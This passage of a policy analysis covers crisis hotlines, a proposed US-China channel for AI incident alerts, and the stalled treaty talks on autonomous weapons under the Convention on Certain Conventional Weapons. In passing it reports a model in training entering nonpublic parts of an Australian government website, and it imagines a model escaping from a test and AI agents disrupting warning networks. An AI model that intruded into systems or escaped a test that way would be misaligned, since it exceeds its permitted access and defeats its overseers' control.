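Three days into the fighting, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake, killing 34 of its crew. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the ship had been hit and that aircraft from an American carrier were on their way only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt. Johnson had explained the aircraft, which the Soviets could see on radar, before they had to come up with their own explanation. A government could send much the same message about a malfunctioning drone.

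On June 10 Kosygin warned that if Israel did not stop its advance, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military." The American ambassador to Moscow, who was at the White House, checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military." Johnson then moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, and a ceasefire took hold the same day. The hotline had conveyed both an earlier reassurance and this threat accurately, which helped the leaders understand each other but did not make either of them milder.

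Johnson answered Kosygin's first message in about an hour, which was fast for 1967 but may be too slow for a crisis that moves as fast as software. Suppose that officials need 10 minutes to draft a message, 20 to get it approved, 5 to send and decrypt it, 10 to translate it and 15 to find someone who can decide. An hour would pass before the other side started its reply. If both governments had approved and translated a standard form in advance, and a duty officer could send it, the process might take 20 minutes, 15 of them spent finding the decision-maker.

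### Defined triggers and routine traffic

The 1963 memorandum left it to each leader to judge what was urgent. In 1971 the two countries specified some events that require notice, in a binding agreement on nuclear accidents. Each must notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that could involve a nuclear detonation. They must also give notice if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. Both duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war.

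An AI agent that disrupted an American or Russian warning network could fall under this agreement, although nobody had such agents in mind in 1971. China is not a party to it. The condition about nuclear war also leaves each government some discretion over whether to report an incident. The Soviet Union is not known to have told the United States about its 1983 false alarm, which became public only in the 1990s.

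Since 1988 the two countries have also operated Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the defense ministry in Moscow. Duty officers there exchange the notices that treaties require, including those of missile launches. Most notices are standard forms with numbered fields, so a Russian officer can read an American one without waiting for a translator. The officers don't need a president's approval to send them, because the treaties already specify what to report.

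Between 2011 and early 2023, the United States and Russia exchanged over 25,000 notices under New START alone, or nearly six a day. Because officers use the link that carries them so often, they notice immediately when it fails. The hotline between leaders carries little real traffic, so its operators practice with hourly test messages. American operators have sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain as tests.

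The centers also provide the closest precedent for an AI incident channel. In 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to use them for urgent questions about cyber incidents. On October 31, 2016, a week before the presidential election, the Obama administration used this link to warn Russia about its interference. American officials described the reply as noncommittal. The link worked, but a channel built to clear up misunderstandings is of little use when the sender already believes the act was deliberate.

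### When nobody sends or answers

On March 9, 2022, during maintenance, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. The two militaries had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it. India acknowledged the accident two days later and eventually dismissed three air force officers. Governments want an AI incident channel for almost exactly this kind of event, but here the existing hotline failed to provide even the first warning.

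When crisis communication between the United States and China has failed, it has usually been because Chinese officials did not respond. The two countries set up a link between their presidents in 1998, but after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to speak to Bill Clinton for several days. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001, the American ambassador spent about 12 hours trying to get an official to return his calls, even though he was a retired admiral who knew Chinese officers personally.

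The two defense ministries added a telephone link in 2008. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China canceled the maritime talks and calls between senior commanders. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart right afterward, and China declined. Its defense ministry said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue.

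Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that the hotline had "just rung in an empty room." Contact remained unreliable after relations improved. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reported that China's defense minister refused to see Austin in November 2024. Biden and Xi had met in Lima only days earlier and agreed on human control over nuclear use.

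The silence has two explanations, which call for different remedies. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne, emphasizes the hierarchy. Low-ranking Chinese officers cannot take the initiative, she says, and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer." This probably describes 2001 well, when leaders in Beijing had to rely on the navy's own account of events.

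In 2023, however, the ministry gave a political reason for declining. The two governments could agree on a short acknowledgment that a duty officer may send without seeking approval, for cases when China cannot answer quickly. But no procedure will help when China chooses not to answer, unless its leaders have already decided to keep the channel out of political disputes.

Russia, like China, has not always answered calls in a crisis. After a missile fell in Poland in November 2022 and killed two people, the top American general, Mark Milley, tried to reach his Russian counterpart and could not. Poland and its allies concluded from their own radar data, without help from Moscow, that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defense missile.

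### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion moved toward politics and trade. No second round took place before Biden left office.

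When the talks resumed, their main concern had shifted from weapons to hackers and other private groups. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to April, when the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

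The proposal for an AI incident alert system became public on September 20. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of consultations on the economy and trade. The proposed channel therefore grew out of trade diplomacy, with Bessent as its main American spokesman.

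Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the channel, for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that the two militaries had agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the Beijing analyst Wang Zichen interprets the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents.

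Officers from both militaries then met in Washington on November 2 and 3. They discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), stresses avoiding miscalculation. Neither account mentions AI.

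The Russian magazine *Profile*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in mid-November that disagreements inside the Trump administration were delaying the memorandum. An older forum still met as planned. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that from November 18 to 20, while the presidents were meeting in Shenzhen, the navies reviewed the year's encounters.

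Bessent gave the fullest American description of the AI channel in a speech in New York on November 10. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. After Shenzhen, he told CNBC about the presidents' understanding on military decisions, but the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried contains nothing about the channel.

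### What is in place and what is undefined

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments' public statements still left most practical questions unanswered.

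| Question | Public answer by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is the channel open? | The governments have agreed to establish it but have not announced that it is operating |
| What triggers an alert? | A "serious" incident involving either country's SI models, with no published threshold |
| Who sends and receives alerts? | Not announced |
| How soon must the other side reply? | No published deadline |
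| What happens after an alert? | Not announced |
| Does it cover military incidents? | Neither government has said |

The United States and China do have the 2008 defense link, the maritime talks and the military working group. The talks and the working group both met in November. An American officer who wanted to explain a drone accident to China that month would have had to use one of these three channels or an embassy.

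In June 2026 a model that OpenAI was training and evaluating entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Without a threshold for alerts, it would have been unclear whether the United States had to report the same intrusion into a Chinese website. The model had crossed a border without permission, but it had done no known damage. It is also unclear whether the United States would have had to send an alert about the false report on the Chinese ship, which the US military had good reason to keep quiet.

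A lower threshold would catch more of these near misses but would also produce more trivial alerts. If officials receive 200 alerts a year and only two matter, they may start to treat them all as routine. One solution would be to send urgent alerts only for anything that the other side might mistake for an attack within the next few hours, and to put everything else in a monthly report.

An incident with a civilian AI model also adds a step before those in the table of the 1963 link, because the company will usually notice the problem first and has to tell its government. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, points out that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, and it recommends emergency channels between these companies and their governments. A fast link between Washington and Beijing would help little if a company took three weeks to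 report that its model had escaped from a test.

It is unclear whether the AI channel covers military incidents, and it would be unwise to assume that a Chinese officer could use it to explain a drone attack. The announcements refer to AI or SI incidents without excluding weapons, and Bessent's aim of preventing misunderstandings would fit a military accident well. But he has described the channel as covering incidents with "models," a term not normally used for armed drones. The talks also began with a concern about nonstate actors, finance officials led the American side, and the militaries are negotiating their own memorandum.

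The two governments also assign responsibility for AI differently. AsiaOne reports that the arms control department in China's foreign ministry is formally responsible for it, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share it. This difference could lead to the same mismatch as in Geneva. The easiest remedy might be to mention AI incidents in the military memorandum and require each channel's duty officers to forward any message the other channel should handle.

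### What a working channel would need

The most detailed proposals come from the Track II dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University convene. In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published recommendations that AsiaOne summarized. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has endorsed them.

Jiang worries about automated exchanges in cyberspace. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. He proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

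"Under investigation" may be the most useful of the three options. A government that can only choose between "accident" and "attack" will wait until it knows which it was, and by then the other side may have responded. If it can say "under investigation", it can honestly report within minutes that the activity is coming from its systems, that it did not expect it, and that it is trying to stop it. The receiver still has to decide whether to believe this, but can watch whether the activity stops.

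Sisson would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang also wants red lines around these systems and around energy, finance and health care, plus a shared definition of "meaningful human control." Such limits would make it clearer when to use the channel than the word "serious" does. If both governments had placed nuclear command networks off limits, any AI agent found in one would require an alert, regardless of the damage it had done.

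MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious. They would have senior officials and technical experts from each country share methods for testing models and reducing risks, without trading concessions. Red lines could follow once the two sides have rebuilt some trust. They also criticize the analyst Paul Triolo's proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" that would define red lines for cyber operations and autonomous military escalation.

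Proponents of regular technical meetings are probably right that these are easier to start and harder to cancel, and their model allows for urgent contact between meetings. But exchanging technical methods does not commit a military to hold its fire, and the naval reviews of the early 1980s suggest that a procedure for incidents can work without much trust. Both approaches could proceed at once, with engineers working out what a useful alert contains while diplomats negotiate when a government must send one.

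#### Proof of who is speaking

Colin Kahl proposes that the two countries agree on ways to verify voice and text in a crisis, so that neither acts on a forgery. The 1963 link's key tapes served this purpose, because a message that decrypted into readable Russian had to come from someone with a copy of the tape. This is stronger evidence than a familiar voice, which AI can now imitate.

A modern link can use digital signatures to verify messages. The sender's computer combines the message with a secret key to produce a code, and the receiver checks that code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a single letter, the check fails. On a voice call, officials could verify the caller by hanging up and calling back on a number they already have, or by asking for a code word that the two sides exchanged in person.

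A signature shows which key someone used, but not whether that person had permission to use it or whether the message is true. The governments could reduce the risk of an unauthorized message by requiring signatures from two officials, but this would slow the alert. A two-signature rule makes sense for a leader's message about nuclear forces, but probably not for a notice that a drone has lost contact with its operators.

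#### Evidence of a malfunction

Sun Chenghao asks for technical evidence that helps the other side tell a malfunction from an attack. Signing an agreement cannot provide this evidence. A drone's owner might release the commands its operators sent, the sensor data it received and the time someone tried to switch it off. If operators ordered the drone three times to turn around before it fired, an accident becomes much more plausible.

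Such records are also secret, for good reason, and a government could forge them. To make forgery harder, the owner could send the other side a digital fingerprint of the log immediately after the incident. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents. If the owner later released a log that did not match the fingerprint, the other side would know that the log had changed since the fingerprint was sent. This leaves less time for forgery, but a government that had planned the attack could have prepared a false log in advance.

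The two sides could agree before any crisis on what a log should record and in what format. Otherwise an investigation might fail because the two navies' drones measure time differently.

#### Links for more than two countries

The Washington–Moscow link connects two capitals, but a crisis could involve several. If an unidentified AI agent disrupted satellites that the United States, China, Russia and India all used, separate bilateral calls could leave the four governments with different accounts of what had happened. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit in California, has designed the CATALINK system for such cases. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), by the institute's Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy, discusses the plans for an AI incident line.

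CATALINK would give each participating leader a simple device for sending secure text messages. The devices would use their own network of radio and satellite connections, which should keep working if a cyberattack or a nuclear explosion disabled ordinary communications. The designers want the hardware and software to be open for inspection, so that neither China nor the United States would have to trust a machine made by the other. Each government could check the device itself or build its own.

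CATALINK's openness helps with trust but does not remove all suspicion, since intelligence agencies will worry about any foreign-designed equipment near a head of state. A multi-party link also makes it harder to speak privately. In 1962 Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which would have been more difficult if allies could read the messages. CATALINK therefore looks less useful as a replacement for bilateral links than as a backup or a channel between states that have no hotline, and it does not ensure that anyone will answer.

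#### Procedures written in advance

Chatham House recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements, because officials in an emergency have no time to negotiate from scratch. It says officials should settle the scope and main obligations early, make the parts easy to adapt to each crisis, and know which existing bodies would carry out the agreements. It cites as a precedent an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The United States had a draft ready years before governments adopted a version of it in Kigali in 2016.

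International organizations could prepare procedures even without a new treaty. Chatham House suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Breaching a red line that states had already agreed on could trigger a protocol automatically.

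These bodies would be too slow to prevent an exchange of fire, and Chatham House itself expects multilateral forums to move too slowly for an emergency. It thinks they are useful for establishing a common language that diplomats can use in private back-channels. They could also help after an incident that affects dozens of countries, most of which have no hotline to the government responsible. Two rival militaries can also prepare common language by writing and translating the first message now and rehearsing sending it.

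### Lies, false reassurance and silence

One objection to an incident channel is that governments can lie over it. In December 1979, Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader. AI makes a related lie more tempting, because a government that attacks with an autonomous system can blame the software.

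Falsely claiming a malfunction still has drawbacks for the sender. It admits that the system was its own, so it cannot deny involvement later. If it also promises to recall the drone or shut down the agent, the other side can check whether it does. The claim also becomes less believable with repetition, and nobody will believe a third "malfunction" that hits a rival's radar. These deterrents are good enough for a long relationship in which incidents are small. They are weaker at the start of a war, when an attacker might need only an hour of hesitation and would not care about its reputation afterward. Militaries should therefore be able to protect their forces while they wait for an explanation, for example by moving ships out of range.

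A channel might also make leaders overconfident. If they assume one message can clear up any accident, they may deploy unreliable systems sooner or patrol more aggressively. Chinese analysts have compared American proposals for crisis communication to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. Nobody has measured whether hotlines have this effect. A more immediate danger is that governments announce a channel and then treat the problem as solved. Regular drills would guard against this by showing whether anyone answers. In a useful drill, each side would send a surprise test alert at night and record how long it took to reach an official who could stop a military operation.

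Unanswered calls are the hardest problem, because the refusal to answer can be deliberate. A government may want its rival to worry, or may see a conversation as a reward for bad behavior. China's 2023 explanation for refusing to talk fits this view. To Beijing, an American call about managing an incident can sound like a request to accept the patrol or arms sale that led to it.

A deadline for replies would make silence easier to interpret, even though it would not force anyone to answer. If duty officers normally acknowledge every alert within 15 minutes, a missing acknowledgment means either that the link has failed or that someone has decided to ignore the alert. Without that practice, the sender cannot tell a refusal from a government that is still deciding how to respond. The governments could also agree that acknowledging an alert implies no position on who was at fault.

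An incident channel is most useful when the owner of a system that has gone wrong reports the problem first. The other government doesn't need to reply, only to make sure that someone reads the message. In the balloon affair, Austin was asking for a conversation, which China could refuse. But China owned the balloon, and said afterward that it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. If that was true, Chinese officials could have told the United States when it drifted toward Alaska, a week before the United States shot it down, and given its altitude and contents. American officials might not have believed them, but they would have had a claim to check while the balloon was still in the air.

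## Binding treaties

Governments can use a binding treaty to try to keep a dangerous weapon out of service before something goes wrong, whereas they use a hotline afterward. The treaty obligation also survives a change of leaders. But treaties take much longer to negotiate than declarations. Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they again put off deciding whether to write binding rules.

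The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The convention contains mostly general provisions. Five attached protocols contain the rules for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add a sixth protocol.

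### From mandate to entry into force

The CCW parties make decisions by consensus, which affects some steps toward a treaty but not others.

| Step | What happens | Effect of the consensus rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The parties decide what a group of delegates may work on, and by when | One objection is enough to block or weaken it |
| Negotiation | Delegates draft the text and bargain over it | Any party can hold up any sentence |
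| Adoption | The parties approve the final wording | One objection is enough to block it |
| Ratification | Each government decides whether to accept the protocol, often with its parliament's approval | None, because a state can refuse only for itself |
| Entry into force | The protocol becomes binding on the states that accepted it, six months after the 20th did so | None |

The CCW decides by consensus, which means that no state formally objects. The default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is easier to meet, because a conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless the participants choose another method. Under consensus, a government that never intends to ratify a CCW protocol can still weaken it for the states that do. Creutz (2026) notes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the consensus rule lets individual great powers block decisions.

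Without the consensus rule, governments whose armies could build a weapon might not attend talks in which smaller states could outvote them, and a ban achieves most when those armies accept it. The best example is the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in October 1995, before such weapons were in wide use. It entered into force in July 1998, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined.

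The CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The parties added a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### What the expert group agreed on

The parties began with informal meetings of experts. In 2016 they created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, and it first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. One was that international humanitarian law, the law that protects civilians and others in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons.

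The group struggled to produce anything more specific. In 2021 it worked for months on an ambitious draft but could not agree on any recommendations, according to Acheson (2021) in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 9*. In 2023 the parties gave it the clearer task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument." Diplomats use "instrument" for a text that may or may not be binding. The group met for 30 days over the next three years and adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026.

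Much of the work followed a two-part approach, in which states would ban the autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully and regulate the rest, for example by requiring tests and human supervision. France and Spain said the final report followed this approach, while Cuba complained that it did not. Their remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week.

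The group did agree on a working description of an autonomous weapon, which had eluded it for years. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the December 2025 draft, referred to weapons and technology that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to a second United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained before the final version was adopted that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended. A navy therefore could not exclude a gun with an automatic mode from the description by saying that sailors normally fire it by hand.

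In den Bosch also distinguished between two ways of assigning targets. If officers pick out a particular formation of tanks for a weapon to attack, people have selected the targets. If they set the weapon to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the weapon selects the targets and counts as autonomous. By this test, the Ukrainian drones that used AI to identify targets within a chosen area near Bakhmut would probably count as autonomous.

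The group reached less agreement on what armies must do with these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft the group was considering in August. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and the delegates' statements show what happened to that draft.

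| Subject | Draft before the final session | Report adopted in September |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | Removed |
| Human control and judgment | Required, with detailed measures | Required, with more general measures |
| Legal review after a system has been modified | Included in the June draft | Removed |
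| Weapons that target people | No specific prohibition | No specific prohibition |

Human Rights Watch attributes the weaker text to several states, including Russia and the United States. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result" and said that its measures for reducing risk still depend on users being able to understand a weapon's likely effects. Norway, which favors negotiations, said that states had not yet decided how much autonomy is acceptable.

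The Red Cross had wanted to add two rules even to the stronger draft. One would have banned autonomous weapons that target people, because software might not recognize that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The other would have allowed autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes.

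### Who wants a treaty, and why

Russia told the September meeting that existing law is sufficient and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It said that autonomous weapons have humanitarian advantages and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. It also called the CCW the best forum for the subject and said that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. This preference is consistent with its opposition to new restrictions, since Russia has a veto in the CCW and would not have one in most other forums.

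The United States prefers voluntary norms, according to Jurist, a legal news service. American delegates told the September meeting that the group needed several more years to work out how existing law applies. Meanwhile, they said, states could exchange information about their practices as a confidence-building measure.

In 2025 the United States also opposed making "human control" a legal standard. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* summarizes the US argument that the term is new, that humanitarian law does not require human control, and that the term means different things to different states. The US–Chinese statements on human control show that the last point is correct. But one purpose of a negotiation is to agree on a meaning, and the United States has used the same undefined term in its own political commitments.

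Israel stressed that the September report did not prejudge whether any future text would be binding, and said it was ready for more discussion in the CCW. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Israel with Russia and the United States as an opponent of a binding treaty. Turkey, a major exporter of drones, told the group that its work should not become the basis for one. India wanted more time and warned against stigmatizing new technology.

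China's position is less clear. It told the September meeting that it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. Since 2018 it has said it favors banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it has defined these very narrowly. In a 2022 paper, China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it can expand its capabilities by learning. A ban on weapons with all five characteristics might not affect any weapon now in use.

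Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand said a binding text would create lasting shared obligations. Several of these states thought another round of discussion would waste time, and Panama suggested that if the group got another mandate without negotiations, it should meet for no more than five days.

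By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor of negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. Those 70 were a majority of the 128 parties, but a two-thirds vote of all parties would have required 86, so consensus was not the only obstacle. In November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. By then, supporters might have won a two-thirds vote.

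### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In October the seven states proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Seventh Review Conference, then suggested a slower schedule, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. His proposal, described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), became the starting point for the conference, which opened on November 16.

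Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Diplomats had expected it to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Once the discussion of autonomous weapons began, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan. The wording then weakened almost by the hour, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

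| Time | Proposed wording | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate," and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement on the main terms |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law | Most of the new rules |
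| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The promise of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Negotiation, prohibitions and restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized it to agree to any negotiations. Løvold, who favors a treaty, is describing meetings that were partly closed, but the Guardian also attributes the collapse to Russian objections. The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on November 21. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding.

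The change of verb may matter less than it seems, because the CCW mandate leaves open whether the text will be a treaty, and any party can insist at the end that it remain voluntary. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted one five years later. But that committee's mandate named a convention, so the delegates knew they were writing a treaty.

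Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward." The description has some merit. In 2021 the parties had asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and they have since progressed to elements of an instrument and now to the instrument itself. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In a video message to the conference, quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), he also asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions," words that the parties deleted on the last night.

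The laser protocol took 33 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, even if every party accepted a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028, it would not take effect until the second half of 2031, about 17 years after the first meeting of experts.

### Routes outside the CCW

On October 29, three weeks before the conference, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The vote shows broad support for international rules, but it is weaker evidence than a promise to join a treaty, because voting for a resolution commits a government to little. Support among the military powers has also shifted. The United States voted for similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024, but against the one in 2025.

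The General Assembly decides by vote, so it could open treaty negotiations that no single state can block. It can also adopt a treaty that failed to win consensus elsewhere, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty in March 2013 at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three. The treaty entered into force in December 2014.

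A group of willing states can also negotiate on its own. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. States negotiated the text in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could have settled disputes, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

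Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. After the CCW parties failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway invited interested states to Oslo in February 2007. They adopted a treaty in May 2008, and it entered into force in August 2010. Both treaty processes moved faster than the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, partly because governments that opposed a ban could not hold up those that wanted one.

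The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster bomb treaty. Parties to the landmine treaty have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States restricted its use of mines for years, and in 2016 its last manufacturer of cluster bombs said it would stop making them, citing falling orders and a difficult political climate. A treaty can therefore influence states that reject it, because companies, allies and voters come to see the weapon as unacceptable.

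Weapons treaties restrain governments less when those governments feel threatened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty, citing the danger from Russia. The treaty allows withdrawal, and these states withdrew when they thought war had become more likely. Governments might likewise leave a treaty limiting autonomous weapons just before a crisis.

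Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than landmines. A landmine is easy to recognize, and many generals had come to think that mines were not worth the harm they did. Autonomy is often software that an army can add to an ordinary drone, and its military value is growing as jamming cuts the links between drones and their operators. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be closest to the landmine treaty, since a mine also attacks whoever comes near it.

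States that want a treaty disagree about leaving the CCW. South Africa supports negotiations but warned in September that moving them elsewhere would deepen divisions. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Løvold argues the opposite, that governments serious about limits will now have to look outside the CCW. Austria already held a conference outside it, in Vienna in April 2024, and 30 states endorsed the conclusions within three months, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*.

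Singapore's objection is strongest for a confrontation between the United States and China, because an outside treaty would bind neither. It is weaker elsewhere. Many countries buy their drones or build them from imported parts, and a treaty could stop its parties from selling some types. It could also cover smaller rivals if both were willing to join. The states in favor could use the next two years in the CCW to write the strongest text they can, and take it to the General Assembly if Russia or the United States refuses to make it binding.

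However, working through the General Assembly does not guarantee American participation. In June 2026, the Assembly sponsored three days of talks in Geneva on military AI more broadly, and the United States was among the countries that stayed away, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

### What such a treaty would do in a crisis

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not help a government explain an accident. If a patrol drone fired on a coast guard vessel, officials would still need a hotline, and the parties to the treaty might not meet for months. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the 2025 annual CCW meeting followed a shortened format and lasted 31 minutes. The navies that reviewed incidents under the 1972 agreement discussed individual encounters in far more detail.

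The treaty would help before a crisis, by removing some of its causes. Suppose states restored the requirement of predictability and the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate. A navy that complied would have to keep its least predictable drones out of service. It would also have to ask how a drone behaves when it meets a rival's automated system. If it could not answer because the rival's software is secret, it would have a legal reason to keep a person in charge of the drone's weapons.

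*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, predicts that without shared limits, accidents and miscalculations will probably soon lead to a spiral of escalation. Such a spiral is possible, but the claim that it will happen soon is hard to support, and the limited evidence from Ukraine does not suggest that it will.

A CCW protocol would also be poorly suited to preventing crises, because the convention covers armed conflict and most encounters between American and Chinese forces happen in peacetime. Lawyers might treat a drone's first shot at a foreign ship as the start of an armed conflict, but a rule that applies only from then on would come too late to prevent the shot. A ban on developing or possessing certain weapons would apply earlier, but Human Rights Watch reports that the September text no longer refers to design and development.

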